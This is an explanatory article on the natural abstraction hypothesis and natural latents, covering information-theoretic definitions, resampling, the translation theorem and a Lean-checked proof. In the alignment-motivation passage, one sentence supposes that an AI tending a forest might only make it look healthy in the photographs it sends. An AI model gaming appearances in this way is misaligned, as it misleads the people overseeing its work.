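# Natural latents: the open conjectures, the proof bounties and how they were settled

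## Background: the natural abstraction hypothesis and the tools used to study it

The natural abstraction hypothesis is the claim that many different minds, if they model the same world, will settle on many of the same high-level concepts, or abstractions. John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people want), described it in a 2022 podcast interview, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*. He also claimed that these abstractions are mostly the ones humans use, and that they come from the small amount of information about any part of the world that still matters far away from it. For example, a water bottle contains roughly 10²³ particles, but six numbers are enough to describe its position and orientation, plus a few more for the lid.

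The way infants learn words counts in favour of the natural abstraction hypothesis. A baby can learn the word "apple" after seeing an apple and hearing the word once or twice. By Wentworth's rough count, a learner with no prior expectation about which sets of images deserve a name would need something like 2 to the power of a million labelled pictures to do the same, so the child must already have most of the concept before hearing the word. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, also point to neural networks as evidence, because researchers find structures inside them that look like human concepts, and engineers can sometimes merge two networks into one that works.

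The evidence from neural networks is weaker than it looks. Developers trained those networks on text, photographs and code that people made, and the networks may resemble one another for that reason. Humans also differ in their concepts, even though their brains are nearly identical. Different languages divide colours in different places, and rival schools in the social sciences describe the same events in different terms. The hypothesis is much easier to believe about trees than about justice, a concept that probably owes a good deal to instincts that evolution happened to give our species.

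Two minds can predict equally well without sharing concepts, so if concepts do converge, something besides accuracy must explain it. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine argued that scientific theories can match on every testable prediction and still have nothing in common internally. *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, an explanatory post on the theory, gives a small example in which Alice treats a string of numbers as rolls of a biased die, Bob models the same numbers with a big, messy neural network, and both give the same odds on every bet. In the interview, Wentworth describes the extreme case of a system that encrypts everything on the way in and decrypts it on the way out. Its behaviour could be optimal, with pure noise in the middle.

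Alignment researchers care about the natural abstraction hypothesis because people state their wishes in terms of their own concepts. Suppose someone wants an AI system to look after a forest. That person cares about trees, as people did long before anyone had heard of the quantum fields that make up trees. "Tree" is a latent variable, meaning one that a model infers, whereas an observable, such as a reading from an eye or a camera, is measured directly. The AI system has its own latent variables, perhaps patterns across millions of numbers in a neural network, but none is labelled "tree". Until someone works out which pattern corresponds to the person's concept, the instruction can't be stated in terms of the system's variables, and the system might only make the forest look healthy in the photographs it sends.

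Wentworth described this difficulty in *The Pointers Problem* (2020) and called it the main conceptual barrier to alignment at the time. Part of the difficulty is that a person can sincerely want ghosts to be happy, even though the concept of a ghost corresponds to nothing in the world. He was more hopeful about the concept of a tree, because the pattern recurs all over the Earth and even an alien with a radically different model of the world could notice that examining one tree gives information about the others.

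Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell have tried to formalize that hope. Their central concept is the natural latent, a latent variable that accounts for everything two observables have in common and about which either observable alone is as informative as both together. In 2025 they offered $500 for a proof of each of two conjectures. The first concerns replacing a noisy natural latent with a noise-free one, and the second concerns whether a largest redundant variable always exists. Their published proof of the first contained an error. In August 2026 Lorell, working with large language models, replaced it with a computer-checked proof. A reader sketched a counterexample to the second conjecture.

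### Measuring information

In practice, the theory's conditions don't hold exactly for a forest or a neural network, so the theory uses quantities from information theory to measure how far a condition is from holding. An example with a coin and a careless clerk illustrates these quantities.

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and a clerk records the result, but gets it wrong 11% of the time. Let X1 be the result of the toss and X2 the clerk's record. The **joint distribution** P[X1,X2] assigns a probability to every combination of the two. Heads recorded as heads and tails recorded as tails each have probability 0.445, and the two possible errors each have probability 0.055. The **conditional distribution** P[X1|X2] gives the probabilities for the coin once we know the record. If the record is heads, the coin landed heads with probability 0.89.

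**Entropy**, H(X), is the average of −log₂ P[X], and it measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0. **Conditional entropy**, H(X1|X2), is the average uncertainty about X1 that remains for someone who knows X2. For the clerk, it is 0.50 bits. It is this high even though the record is right 89 times in 100, because nobody can tell when the record is wrong.

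When H(Y|X) is close to zero, X very nearly determines Y. In an example from Wentworth and Lorell, Carol has a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. Before anyone sees the flips, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about the majority in the first batch. Seeing only the second batch reduces this to 0.058 bits. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from coins whose bias is close to one half, where the two batches can easily have different majorities.

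**Mutual information** is how much learning one variable reduces uncertainty about another: I(X1;X2) = H(X1) − H(X1|X2). For the coin and the clerk, it is 1 − 0.50 = 0.50 bits. Mutual information is the same in both directions and is zero exactly when the two variables are independent.

**Conditional mutual information**, I(X1;Λ|X2), measures how much Λ adds about X1 for someone who already knows X2. Let X1 be the coin, X2 the first clerk's book and Λ a second clerk's record. If the second clerk copies from the book, however badly, her record adds 0 bits about the coin for anyone who has read the book. If she looks at the coin herself and never errs, it adds the missing 0.50 bits. Knowing a third variable can also make two independent variables dependent. Two separate fair coins share no information, but someone who knows whether they match can work out one from the other, so the conditional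 mutual information is 1 bit.

The last quantity, **KL divergence**, measures how poorly one distribution, Q, approximates the true distribution, P. D(P‖Q) is the average of log₂(P/Q) under P. Treating a fair coin as one that lands heads 75% of the time gives a divergence of 0.21 bits. Treating the 75% coin as fair gives 0.19, so the order matters. If Q gives probability zero to something that can happen under P, the divergence is infinite. Mutual information is itself a KL divergence, from the true joint distribution to the one in which each variable keeps its own distribution but the two are independent. For the coin and the clerk, that calculation gives 0.50 bits again.

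### Diagrams and their errors

Wentworth and Lorell do much of their reasoning with Bayes nets, small diagrams of variables joined by arrows. Most people use a Bayes net to build a distribution out of simpler pieces. *Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets* (2023) instead starts with a distribution and treats the diagram as a claim about it that can be approximately true.

Take X1→X2→Λ. This is the claim that Λ depends on X1 only through X2. The chain rule of probability splits any distribution over the three variables into P[X1] · P[X2|X1] · P[Λ|X1,X2]. The diagram forces a simpler product, Q = P[X1] · P[X2|X1] · P[Λ|X2], in which X1 no longer appears in the last factor. The error of the diagram is the KL divergence from the true distribution P to Q. The first two factors are the same in both products and cancel:

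D(P‖Q) = average of log₂( P[Λ|X1,X2] / P[Λ|X2] )

= H(Λ|X2) − H(Λ|X1,X2) = I(X1;Λ|X2)

The diagram holds exactly if the second clerk copies the first clerk's book, but has an error of 0.50 bits if the second clerk looks at the coin instead.

The diagrams X1→X2→Λ, X1←X2→Λ and X1←X2←Λ all have the same error, so their arrows are not claims about causes. The 2023 post calls this the re-rooting rule and illustrates it with an assembly line. A badly drilled hole at one step causes a bad fit at the next, and the faults accumulate, but a statistician could also start from the widget's state after the third step and infer what probably happened at the second and then the first. Both approaches describe the same distribution. The error of a three-variable chain depends on which variable is in the middle. If B is between A and C, the error is I(A;C|B). For instance, X1←Λ→X2 means that X1 and X2 are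 independent given Λ, and its error is I(X1;X2|Λ).

An arrow also allows dependence between two variables but doesn't require it. Three mutually independent variables satisfy every diagram over them, because only the missing arrows impose constraints.

The diagram Y←X→Y, with the same variable at both ends, means that Y is a function of X, because two identical copies of Y can be independent given X only if X determines Y. The diagram's error is H(Y|X). For Carol, where Y is the majority in her first batch and X is her second batch, the diagram holds to within 0.058 bits.

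The main attraction of this approach is that errors add up in a simple way over the course of a proof. For example, if each of three dice shares at most 0.01 bits of information with the other two, then the dice are jointly independent to within 0.03 bits. Other rules combine two diagrams into a new one whose error is at most the sum of the two original errors. A proof for the exact case can then often carry over to the approximate case with little extra work.

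These errors are averages, though, so they can be small even when there is a large failure in a rare case. If Λ adds one bit of information about X1 when X2 takes a value that occurs once in a thousand trials, and adds none otherwise, the error of X1→X2→Λ is only 0.001 bits.

### What a Lean proof is

The 2026 proof is written in Lean, which its chief architect, Leo de Moura (2026), describes in *Lean* as both a programming language and a proof assistant, with one language for definitions and proofs. An author writes the definitions, states the theorem and supplies a fully formal proof. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows. The check is the same whether a mathematician or a language model wrote the proof, and however many failed attempts came first.

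A reader still has to check a theorem's statement and every definition it relies on, but can leave checking the proof to Lean, even if it runs to thousands of lines. As The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* points out, Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that it is the statement anyone meant to prove. Suppose the intended theorem is that a single number C bounds some ratio for every probability distribution. If "there is a C" and "for every distribution" are swapped, the file instead states that each distribution has some C that bounds its ratio. That is close to trivial, and the kernel would accept a correct proof of it too. A mistake in the definition of entropy could cause a similar problem.

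A Lean file can look finished when it is not, because Lean lets an author write "sorry" in place of a proof, or declare a new axiom and rely on it. A single command lists everything that a theorem assumes, and for an ordinary finished proof the list contains at most three standard axioms.

The manual recommends more caution with unreviewed AI-written proofs, which it groups with deliberately misleading code. It suggests checking them with a tool called comparator. Someone trustworthy writes a short file containing the theorem and its definitions but no proof. Comparator checks that the submission proves exactly that theorem with no extra axioms, and in its strictest mode it runs the proof through several independently written kernels. A false proof could still get through because of a bug common to all the kernels, or a flaw in Lean's logic or in comparator itself. The more ordinary risk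 is that the trusted file misstates the theorem.

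## Early results on redundant information

Wentworth's first results were about how much information about one part of a single world model is still available far from that part. They did not involve two minds comparing concepts.

### The Telephone Theorem

In the game of Telephone, players whisper a message down a line, and the last player usually announces something very different from the original. In *The Telephone Theorem* (2021), Wentworth modelled the physical world as this kind of game. A toaster's heat can reach a thermometer across the kitchen only through the layers of air in between, and each layer is like a player.

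The mathematical setting is a chain of variables, M₀→M₁→M₂→…, in which each variable screens off the earlier ones from the later ones. Someone who knows M₅ learns nothing more about M₆ by looking at M₀ to M₄. Wentworth builds such chains by drawing nested boundaries, called Markov blankets, around a region. Whatever is inside a boundary can affect the outside only through the boundary. The variables can also represent a system at successive times, such as snapshots of a box of gas.

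Suppose a second clerk copies the careless clerk's record of the coin toss, a third copies the second's, and so on, and each gets it wrong 11% of the time. The first record carries 0.50 bits about the coin, the second 0.29 and the tenth 0.005. But if every clerk copies the date at the top of the page perfectly, the thousandth record is as good a source for the date as the first. Wentworth's theorem generalizes this. Information survives in the long run only if it is carried by quantities that each layer passes on almost perfectly, with the error shrinking to zero as the chain goes on.

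The proof starts from the mutual information I(M₀;Mₙ). It can never rise along the chain, because Mₙ₊₁ depends on M₀ only through Mₙ, and it can never fall below zero. If it is finite to begin with, it must therefore level off, and the loss at each step must shrink towards zero. That loss is a conditional mutual information:

I(M₀;Mₙ) − I(M₀;Mₙ₊₁) = I(M₀;Mₙ|Mₙ₊₁)

Suppose the loss at some step is exactly zero. Then Mₙ adds nothing about M₀ for someone who already knows Mₙ₊₁. Because the variables form a chain, Mₙ₊₁ also adds nothing for someone who knows Mₙ. Both must therefore give the same odds on M₀:

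P[M₀|Mₙ] = P[M₀|Mₙ₊₁]

The left side depends only on Mₙ and the right side only on Mₙ₊₁, yet they are always equal. This shared set of odds is the conserved quantity. In a sealed box of gas, molecular collisions quickly scramble almost everything about the initial state, leaving only the energy, the number of molecules and the volume useful for long-range prediction.

The conservation only has to become exact in the limit. Suppose someone cuts two pieces of string to match an original, discards the original, and repeats this with each new piece. Each cut adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 mm. After ten rounds there are 1,024 pieces, none exactly the length of the piece it was cut from. But the average length typically shifts by about 0.7 mm in the first round and only 0.03 mm in the tenth. However many rounds follow, the average still measures the original string's length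 with a standard error of at most 1 mm. Information about that length is therefore never lost, even though the averages of two successive rounds never agree exactly.

One reader commented on *The Telephone Theorem* that the mathematics looked close to a tautology, because the best summary of Mₙ for predicting M₀ is the odds on M₀ given Mₙ, and those odds eventually stop changing. The reader also noticed that the published proof covered only the case in which the information stops falling, whereas in a real chain the information might approach its limit without reaching it.

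A more serious problem for the natural abstraction hypothesis is that the theorem puts no limit on the size of the conserved quantity. A line of perfect photocopiers satisfies the theorem while preserving every detail of the page. If a few numbers are enough to describe a water bottle from across the room, that is because our universe is noisy and chaotic in the right way, which the theorem doesn't establish.

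The summary can also depend on direction. In the AXRP interview, host Daniel Filan imagined a house with two directional antennas, one broadcasting *The Simpsons* and the other the heart rates of everyone inside. Wentworth agreed that drawing boundaries outwards along one beam would give a different abstraction from drawing them along the other.

### Abstraction as what resampling conserves

In February 2022 Wentworth proposed a definition that doesn't depend on direction. *Abstractions as Redundant Information* defines abstractions as redundant information, meaning information that is available from many different places. In its opening example, someone who doesn't know that pencils are usually made of wood around a graphite core can learn this from any of a huge number of pencils, and then predict what the others are made of. Similarly, a patch of a hundred or so atoms anywhere on the surface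 of a spinning gear is enough to estimate the gear's speed.

To make "redundant" precise, he asked what would survive if someone kept deleting parts of the system and filling them in from the rest:

1. Start with variables X1, …, XN, their joint distribution, and a value for each variable.
2. Pick one variable at random and delete its value.
3. Draw a new value from that variable's distribution given the current values of all the others.
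4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a long time, then see what the final values still reveal about the initial ones.

Deleting and redrawing a value in this way is called resampling. (Wentworth and Lorell's 2025 proof uses a single resampling step.) Statisticians use almost the same procedure, called Gibbs sampling, to generate samples from complicated distributions. They usually want information about the starting point to disappear as fast as possible, while Wentworth was interested in the information that disappears slowly.

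In his main example, each variable is one person's genome. Suppose we delete one genome and resample it based on the others. At most positions all the other genomes agree, so the new genome matches them. At a few positions they differ. If 10% of the others carry a particular mutation, the new genome will have it with roughly 10% probability, whether or not the deleted one did. Resampling therefore immediately erases the information about whether this person had the mutation, but it preserves the sequence that everyone shares.

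It also preserves the mutation's frequency for a while. If 100 people out of 1,000 have the mutation at the start, a thousand redraws will typically change that number by about 13. After a million redraws, the number will usually be far from 100.

Wentworth sketched proofs of two theorems about systems in which each variable interacts directly with only a few neighbours. The first is that the system keeps this local structure even after we condition on everything that resampling conserves. The second, an improved Telephone Theorem, is that given the conserved information, the mutual information between two layers falls to zero as they get further apart. This holds however we draw the layers, so a single summary works for every direction. For example, once we know the gear's rotation speed, the vibrations of one chunk of metal give no information about those of a distant chunk.

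The improved theorem holds because information that travels a long way must be computable from each of many separate layers. Deleting a variable in one layer and redrawing it can't destroy that information, because the other layers still contain it and the new value has to be consistent with them. Resampling therefore conserves any information that reaches far away.

### The Gaussian objection

In most finite systems, however, resampling eventually destroys all information about the starting point. Later that month, a commenter on *The Big Picture of Alignment Talk Part 2*, a recorded talk by Wentworth, raised the case of imperfectly correlated Gaussian (normally distributed) variables. The commenter first thought that their values would shrink towards the mean, then realized that this was wrong because every redraw adds fresh noise. Even so, with a finite number of such variables, the information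 about the starting point should drop to zero, which was a problem for the definition.

For example, suppose X1 and X2 are Gaussian with a correlation of 0.9, and we redraw them in turn, starting with X2, each given the latest value of the other. Each redraw multiplies the newest value's correlation with the original X1 by 0.9. The newest value carries 1.2 bits about the original X1 after one redraw, 0.09 bits after ten and 0.00002 bits after fifty.

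Information is also lost in systems that aren't Gaussian. If we alternately redraw the coin and the clerk's record, the information falls to 0.005 bits after ten redraws, exactly as it did along the line of clerks. *Abstractions as Redundant Information* already made the general point that if every combination of values has some probability, however small, then resampling a finite system for long enough leads to the same distribution from any starting point.

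Wentworth answered in that post that large systems lose information very slowly. Suppose we have N measurements of a stick's length, each with a standard error of σ. In each round we redraw the length given the measurements, and then all the measurements given the new length. After T rounds, the average measurement has drifted by about σ√(2T/N). With 10,000 measurements and a standard error of 1 mm, the drift is about 0.1 mm after 50 rounds and 1 mm after 5,000. A gear has so many atoms that its rotation speed would persist through any number of rounds anyone could run.

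To get a clean theorem from this, Wentworth let the number of variables go to infinity. The number of rounds also goes to infinity, and the result depends on which limit is taken first. The information about the stick disappears if the rounds go first and lasts forever if the variables do. Wentworth wrote that he was aiming for "physics-level rigor", expected the proofs to contain subtle errors, and hoped a mathematician would sort out the limits. Replying to another comment on the talk, about how fast the noise builds up, he said that finite versions of the theorems had been a major focus of his for the past couple of weeks.

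I think it is fair to say the answer works for sticks and gears but leaves the definition incomplete.

Conservation became a matter of degree, and the theory did not specify how slowly a system must lose information for that information to count as an abstraction.

The post was nonetheless optimistic. Wentworth wrote that if the proofs held up, one part of the natural abstraction hypothesis was "basically proven": that a summary much smaller than the system can hold all the information relevant far away. He listed the summary's size among the details still to be addressed, but it is hard to accept as a detail because most of the claim is that the summary is small.

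### The 2023 review

In March 2023 Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner published a long review of the programme, after checking their understanding of it with Wentworth. They wrote out a full proof of the Telephone Theorem, including the case where information approaches its limit without reaching it.

They also wrote out a proof, with some technical conditions left to settle, of Wentworth's extension of the Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem. Under the original theorem, a fixed number of statistics can summarize any number of repeated measurements only if their distribution belongs to a convenient class called the exponential family. For normally distributed measurements, for example, the mean and standard deviation are enough. Wentworth extended the result from repeated measurements to networks of different variables, and told AXRP that it was a reason to use exponential-family distributions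 for abstractions in general. He had also hoped to connect it to resampling, but by the time of the review he had found that his proof of the connection was wrong, and he put the chance that the claim itself was false at 80%.

The results on redundancy were still sketches. The reviewers pointed out that nobody had settled in what sense the resampling process converges, or exactly what it converges to. They reached a similar verdict on a newer idea of Wentworth's, the minimal latent. This is the smallest variable that, once known, makes all the observed variables independent of one another.

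The argument that a minimal latent contains only redundant information starts by leaving out one variable, X1. Once we know the values of all the others, only X1 is uncertain, so no correlations remain. The other variables, taken together, therefore also make everything independent. The minimal latent is the smallest variable that does this, so it can't contain any information about the system that the others lack. The same is true if we leave out any other variable instead, so the minimal latent's information about the system is still available when any one variable is missing. The reviewers wanted a more precise version of this argument, and a proof that minimal latents exist in a reasonably wide range of cases.

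The reviewers' main criticism was that the theorems describe infinite limits, while useful abstractions apply at finite distances. A gear's rotation speed matters to someone standing a few feet away but is lost in the noise in another galaxy, so a theory of what survives at infinite distance would discard it. The reviewers also rejected the phrase "basically proven", because none of the theorems showed that the summaries were small.

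Another criticism was that redundancy depends on the choice of variables. Suppose two particles stay close together, either both on the left or both on the right. The position of either one reveals the side, so that information is redundant. But a physicist could also describe the pair by their midpoint and the gap between them. Then only the midpoint reveals the side, so the information is no longer redundant, although nothing about the particles has changed.

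The reviewers also doubted that shared information amounts to a shared concept. Some functions are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. If one system stores a message and another stores the output of such a function for that message, their mutual information is as high as it could be, yet nobody could translate the second system's version back into the first's.

Wentworth accepted much of this. He agreed about infinite limits and representation, said he was working on both, and conceded that he had overstated what he had proved about small summaries. He defended the informal proofs by saying that approximation was clearly the right setting but he hadn't yet known how to handle it, so polishing the infinite versions would have meant formalizing the wrong thing. When a reviewer replied that most of the work still lay in the finite case, Wentworth acknowledged that it had been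 harder than he expected.

He did not accept the criticism about variables. He argued that physical interactions are local, so there is a strongly preferred way to divide up the world and no reason to use variables that mix together distant patches of it. The reviewer answered that the centre of mass of a large collection of particles mixes them all together, and that physicists find it a perfectly reasonable variable.

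### The need for approximate results

In May 2023 Wentworth published a theorem that holds exactly for a finite number of resampling rounds. If each round redraws only variables that aren't neighbours, an influence can spread by at most one neighbour per round. Two regions far enough apart therefore can't have been affected by the same redraw, so they are exactly independent given the starting values of the whole system. But those starting values are as large as the system itself. To get a useful summary, Wentworth still had to discard most of them, which required approximations.

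Exact conditions fail with even the slightest error. Suppose a clerk records a fair coin toss wrongly once in a million times. The coin and the record share 0.99998 bits of information out of a possible 1. But every combination of coin and record is possible, so no function of the coin always equals a function of the record unless both functions are constant. By the standard of exact conservation, the coin and the record have no more in common than two separate coins. A usable theorem must therefore guarantee that small errors in its conditions lead to only small errors in its conclusion.

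The early theorems also involved only one probability distribution. Wentworth told a commenter on *Abstractions as Redundant Information* that everything in it took place in a "God's eye" model, and that he would turn to the agents inside the world later. Another reader pointed out that each new value in the resampling process comes from an observer's probability distribution, so two observers with different models might find that different information survives. Natural latents, which Wentworth and Lorell developed next, have conditions that can hold approximately and a guarantee that relates one observer's latent variables to another's.

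## Natural latents and the translation theorem

A natural latent captures all the information that two observables share and nothing else. *A visual guide to natural latents* introduces the idea with a mixed bed of tall yellow sunflowers and short red tulips, where height and colour are strongly correlated. Within either species, a plant's height gives no information about its exact shade, so species accounts for the whole correlation. Either height or colour is also enough to identify the species.

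### The two definitions

A latent Λ is any variable that someone adds to the observables X1 and X2 by specifying P[Λ|X1,X2], its distribution given their values. Adding it leaves the distribution of the observables unchanged. Λ is a **stochastic natural latent** if it satisfies two conditions:

- **Mediation:** X1 and X2 are independent given Λ. The error is I(X1;X2|Λ), the shared information that Λ leaves unexplained.
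- **Redundancy:** either observable alone tells as much about Λ as both together. There are two errors, I(Λ;X1|X2) and I(Λ;X2|X1), because the condition can fail for either observable.

A **deterministic natural latent** also satisfies mediation, but each observable alone must determine the latent's value. The redundancy errors are then H(Λ|X1) and H(Λ|X2). This requirement is stricter because X2 can't remove more uncertainty about Λ than remains once X1 is known, so I(Λ;X2|X1) is at most H(Λ|X1). Under either definition, Λ is natural to within ε if each of its errors is at most ε.

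Suppose X1 is the first 1,000 rolls of a biased die and X2 is the next 1,000. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* gives the die's bias, meaning the long-run frequency of each face, as a natural latent over the two batches. Mediation holds because someone who knows the bias learns nothing about the second batch from the first. Redundancy holds approximately because either batch alone gives a good estimate of the bias. If a face has a one in six probability, its frequency in a batch will typically be within about 1.2 percentage points of that probability.

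We have to round the bias to get a deterministic latent. The exact bias has infinitely many decimal places, and no batch can determine them all, so H(Λ|X1) is infinite.

Even as a stochastic latent, the exact bias has redundancy errors that don't shrink as the batches get longer. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (July 2026) shows that, for a die with two faces, the second batch adds about half a bit of information about the exact bias, because doubling the number of rolls halves the variance of an estimate. A six-sided die has five frequencies that can vary freely, so each error is about 2.5 bits. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, two batches of 1,000 rolls share about 15 bits. Longer batches share more, so the errors become small by comparison.

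Rounding reduces the redundancy errors but increases the mediation error. In the earlier example, Carol flipped a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and noted whether heads or tails came up more often, which is about as coarse as rounding can get. A second batch of 1,000 flips leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's majority. But the two batches share about 3.9 bits, and the majority accounts for only 0.94 of them, leaving a mediation error of about 2.9 bits.

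### Adding noise

Suppose someone appends N, the result of an unrelated coin toss, to a latent Λ. Knowing N doesn't help anyone predict X1 or X2, so the errors of a stochastic natural latent don't change:

I(X1;X2|Λ,N) = I(X1;X2|Λ)

I(Λ,N;X1|X2) = I(Λ;X1|X2)

The pair (Λ,N) is therefore as good a stochastic natural latent as Λ was. It is a much worse deterministic one, because neither observable reveals how the extra toss came out:

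H(Λ,N|X1) = H(Λ|X1) + 1

Each further toss adds another bit to both deterministic redundancy errors.

Some of the randomness in a latent can be relevant, though. For example, the careless clerk records a fair coin toss wrongly 11% of the time. We can explain the whole correlation between coin and record by positing a hidden fair coin that each of them copies independently, with a 5.8% chance of error. When the coin and the record agree, there is a 99.6% chance that the hidden coin matches them. When they disagree, the hidden coin is equally likely to match either one. The table gives the errors of this latent and a few others, in bits.

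| Latent | Mediation error | Stochastic redundancy errors | Deterministic redundancy errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constant | 0.50 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| The coin and the record together | 0 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.50 and 0.50 |
| The hidden coin | 0 | 0.18 and 0.18 | 0.32 and 0.32 |
| The hidden coin plus an unrelated toss | 0 | 0.18 and 0.18 | 1.32 and 1.32 |

A constant satisfies redundancy perfectly because it contains no information, while the coin and the record together satisfy mediation perfectly because they contain everything. The hard part is satisfying both conditions at once. (The first bounty concerned whether a good stochastic natural latent always implies a reasonably good deterministic one.)

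### When natural latents exist

An exact deterministic natural latent exists only if some function of X1 always equals some function of X2, and the two observables are independent given that shared value. Species qualifies if every sunflower is taller and yellower than every tulip. A constant also qualifies if the observables are independent.

*Two Classical Answers to "What do Two Variables Share?"* (June 2026) relates this to two older measures of common information. In 1973 Peter Gács and János Körner measured the largest variable that two people can each compute with certainty from their own observation. In 1975 Aaron Wyner measured the information in the simplest variable that makes the two observations independent. The mutual information is always at least the first measure and at most the second. For the coin and the clerk, the first measure is 0 bits, the mutual information is 0.50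 bits and the second measure is 0.86 bits. An exact natural latent exists only when all three are equal, and a little noise usually makes them differ.

The approximate case has limits of its own. For any latent over any two observables, the errors satisfy an identity:

I(Λ;X1|X2) + I(Λ;X2|X1) = I(Λ;X1,X2) − I(X1;X2) + I(X1;X2|Λ)

When the mediation error is zero, the total redundancy error equals the information Λ has about the observables minus the information they share, so the hidden coin's two redundancy errors add up to 0.86 − 0.50 = 0.36 bits. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* uses this identity to find the best possible latent for two correlated Gaussian variables. As their correlation approaches 1, the smallest achievable value for the worst of the three errors rises to about 0.21 bits. At a correlation of exactly 1, the variables are identical and this minimum drops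 to zero.

The usefulness of any theorem about natural latents depends on how large its errors are compared with the information the observables share. An error of a fifth of a bit matters little when two observables share hundreds of bits, but it could equal most of the information shared by two weakly related observables.

### The translation theorem

Suppose Alice and Bob watch the same two batches of die rolls. Alice's latent is the rounded frequency of each face. Bob has never thought about frequencies, and his latent is the mass and position of a lead weight inside the die.

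In September 2025 Wentworth and Lorell asked when Alice can guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, without knowing which latent Bob uses. They made three assumptions:

1. Alice and Bob give the same probability to every possible combination of X1 and X2. They may disagree about anything else.
2. They divide the data into X1 and X2 in the same way.
3. Each person's latent satisfies mediation in that person's own model.

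Under the third assumption, a latent must explain why the observations are related, which is what scientists usually want from a hidden variable. Under these assumptions, Alice's guarantee holds if and only if her latent is a deterministic natural latent. The result also holds approximately. When the conditions hold with small errors, Bob's latent leaves little uncertainty about Alice's.

The guarantee comes from a simpler theorem, which states that every mediator determines every redund. A mediator is any latent that satisfies mediation, and a redund, in this deterministic setting, is any variable that each observable determines on its own. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* compares the mediator to a pipe between X1 and X2. Information can get from one to the other only through the pipe, so anything present at both ends must have gone through it.

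Let Λ be the mediator and Λ′ the redund. Wentworth and Lorell prove the theorem with diagrams:

1. Start with X1←Λ→X2, whose error is I(X1;X2|Λ).
2. Attach a copy of Λ′ to X1. If X1 nearly determines Λ′, then nothing else in the diagram can add much about Λ′, so this step increases the error by at most H(Λ′|X1).
3. Attach another copy of Λ′ to X2, which adds at most H(Λ′|X2). The diagram is now Λ′←X1←Λ→X2→Λ′.
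4. Drop X1 and X2, which can't increase the error. This leaves Λ′←Λ→Λ′, the diagram for "Λ determines Λ′", whose error is H(Λ′|Λ).

They call the rule behind the second and third steps the Dangly Bit Lemma. The same argument also works without diagrams. First, split the uncertainty about Λ′ into the part that X1 would remove and the part that would remain:

H(Λ′|Λ) = I(Λ′;X1|Λ) + H(Λ′|Λ,X1)

The last term is at most H(Λ′|X1), because extra knowledge can't increase average uncertainty. For the other term, X2 and Λ′ together tell at least as much about X1 as Λ′ does alone:

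I(Λ′;X1|Λ) ≤ I(X1;X2|Λ) + I(Λ′;X1|Λ,X2)

Here the last term is at most H(Λ′|X2), because X1 can't remove more uncertainty about Λ′ than there is. Putting these together gives the theorem:

H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ I(X1;X2|Λ) + H(Λ′|X1) + H(Λ′|X2)

In Carol's example, the coin's bias is an exact mediator between the two batches of flips. The first batch determines its own majority exactly, and the second determines it to within 0.058 bits. The theorem therefore guarantees that someone who knows the bias has at most 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's majority, and the actual uncertainty is about 0.041 bits. Wentworth and Lorell state a looser bound of 0.12 bits, which counts the larger redundancy error twice, and leave the improvement as an exercise.

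*(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* leaves open whether a small conditional entropy means that some function gives the right answer with high probability. A standard inequality shows that it does. If the conditional entropy is h bits, the best guess is wrong with probability at most h/2, so guessing the majority from the bias is wrong at most 2.9% of the time.

### Minimality, maximality and uniqueness

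A deterministic natural latent is both a mediator and a redund, so the theorem applies to it in either role.

As a redund, a natural latent is a function of every mediator, so any variable that explains the relation between X1 and X2 must contain all of its information. This makes it the smallest mediator. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use this property to find concepts that will survive a change of theory. For instance, any sizeable chunk of a gas at equilibrium is enough to determine the temperature, and distant chunks are roughly independent given the temperature. If a future theory makes the same predictions about two chunks and fully explains the relation between them, its hidden variables must approximately determine the temperature.

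A natural latent is a mediator, so it determines every redund, meaning anything that can be worked out from X1 alone and also from X2 alone. It is therefore the largest redund. In the die example, whether sixes are more common than ones is a redund, apart from close calls, and anyone who knows the bias can determine it.

Suppose Λ and Λ′ are both deterministic natural latents over the same observables. Each is both a mediator and a redund, so, up to the errors, each determines the other and they are the same variable under different names. This is the strongest form of agreement in the theory, but it requires both observers to have found a natural latent. If only Alice has one, translation is guaranteed only from Bob's latent to hers. For example, Bob's lead weight determines the frequencies, but many different weights could produce the same frequencies, so Alice may not be able to infer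 from her latent which one is in the die.

### Why the conditions are necessary

Wentworth and Lorell also proved the converse, that only a natural latent gives Alice her guarantee. Bob can use any mediator, and X1 is one because once he knows X1, he can learn nothing more about it from X2. If he chooses X1 as his latent, Alice's latent must be a function of X1. He could also choose X2, so her latent must be a function of X2 as well. Together, these two requirements are the redundancy condition.

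An observer could plausibly use X1 as their latent, for example by predicting the second batch directly from the first without any concept of a die's bias.

This half of the theorem shows that Alice needs a natural latent to guarantee that she can translate it for every possible Bob. If her latent is not natural, she may still be able to translate it into the terms of the particular Bob she meets. The argument also assumes that Alice's latent mediates, because mediation doesn't follow from the guarantee. A constant, for example, is a function of everything, so Alice could always translate it, but it would tell Bob nothing.

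The other half of the theorem needs only Alice's redundancy and Bob's mediation, not Alice's mediation. For example, Carol's majority leaves 2.9 bits of shared information unexplained, but anyone who knows the coin's bias can translate it almost perfectly. Coarse concepts can therefore be easier to translate than precise ones, though they leave more out.

The theorem guarantees only that a function from Bob's latent to Alice's exists. That function may be practically impossible to compute, as the 2023 reviewers objected. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that two people would still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents.

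### What the stochastic version cost

An earlier version of the paper, which Wentworth and Lorell finished in March 2025, used stochastic natural latents and gave a weaker guarantee. Alice's latent was only a stochastic function of Bob's, meaning a function of Bob's latent plus fresh random noise. Bob's latent contains all the information about the observables that Alice's does, but it need not determine hers. For example, if Alice's latent includes an unrelated coin toss, Bob can toss his own coin to get a variable with the right distribution, but the two tosses will match only half the time.

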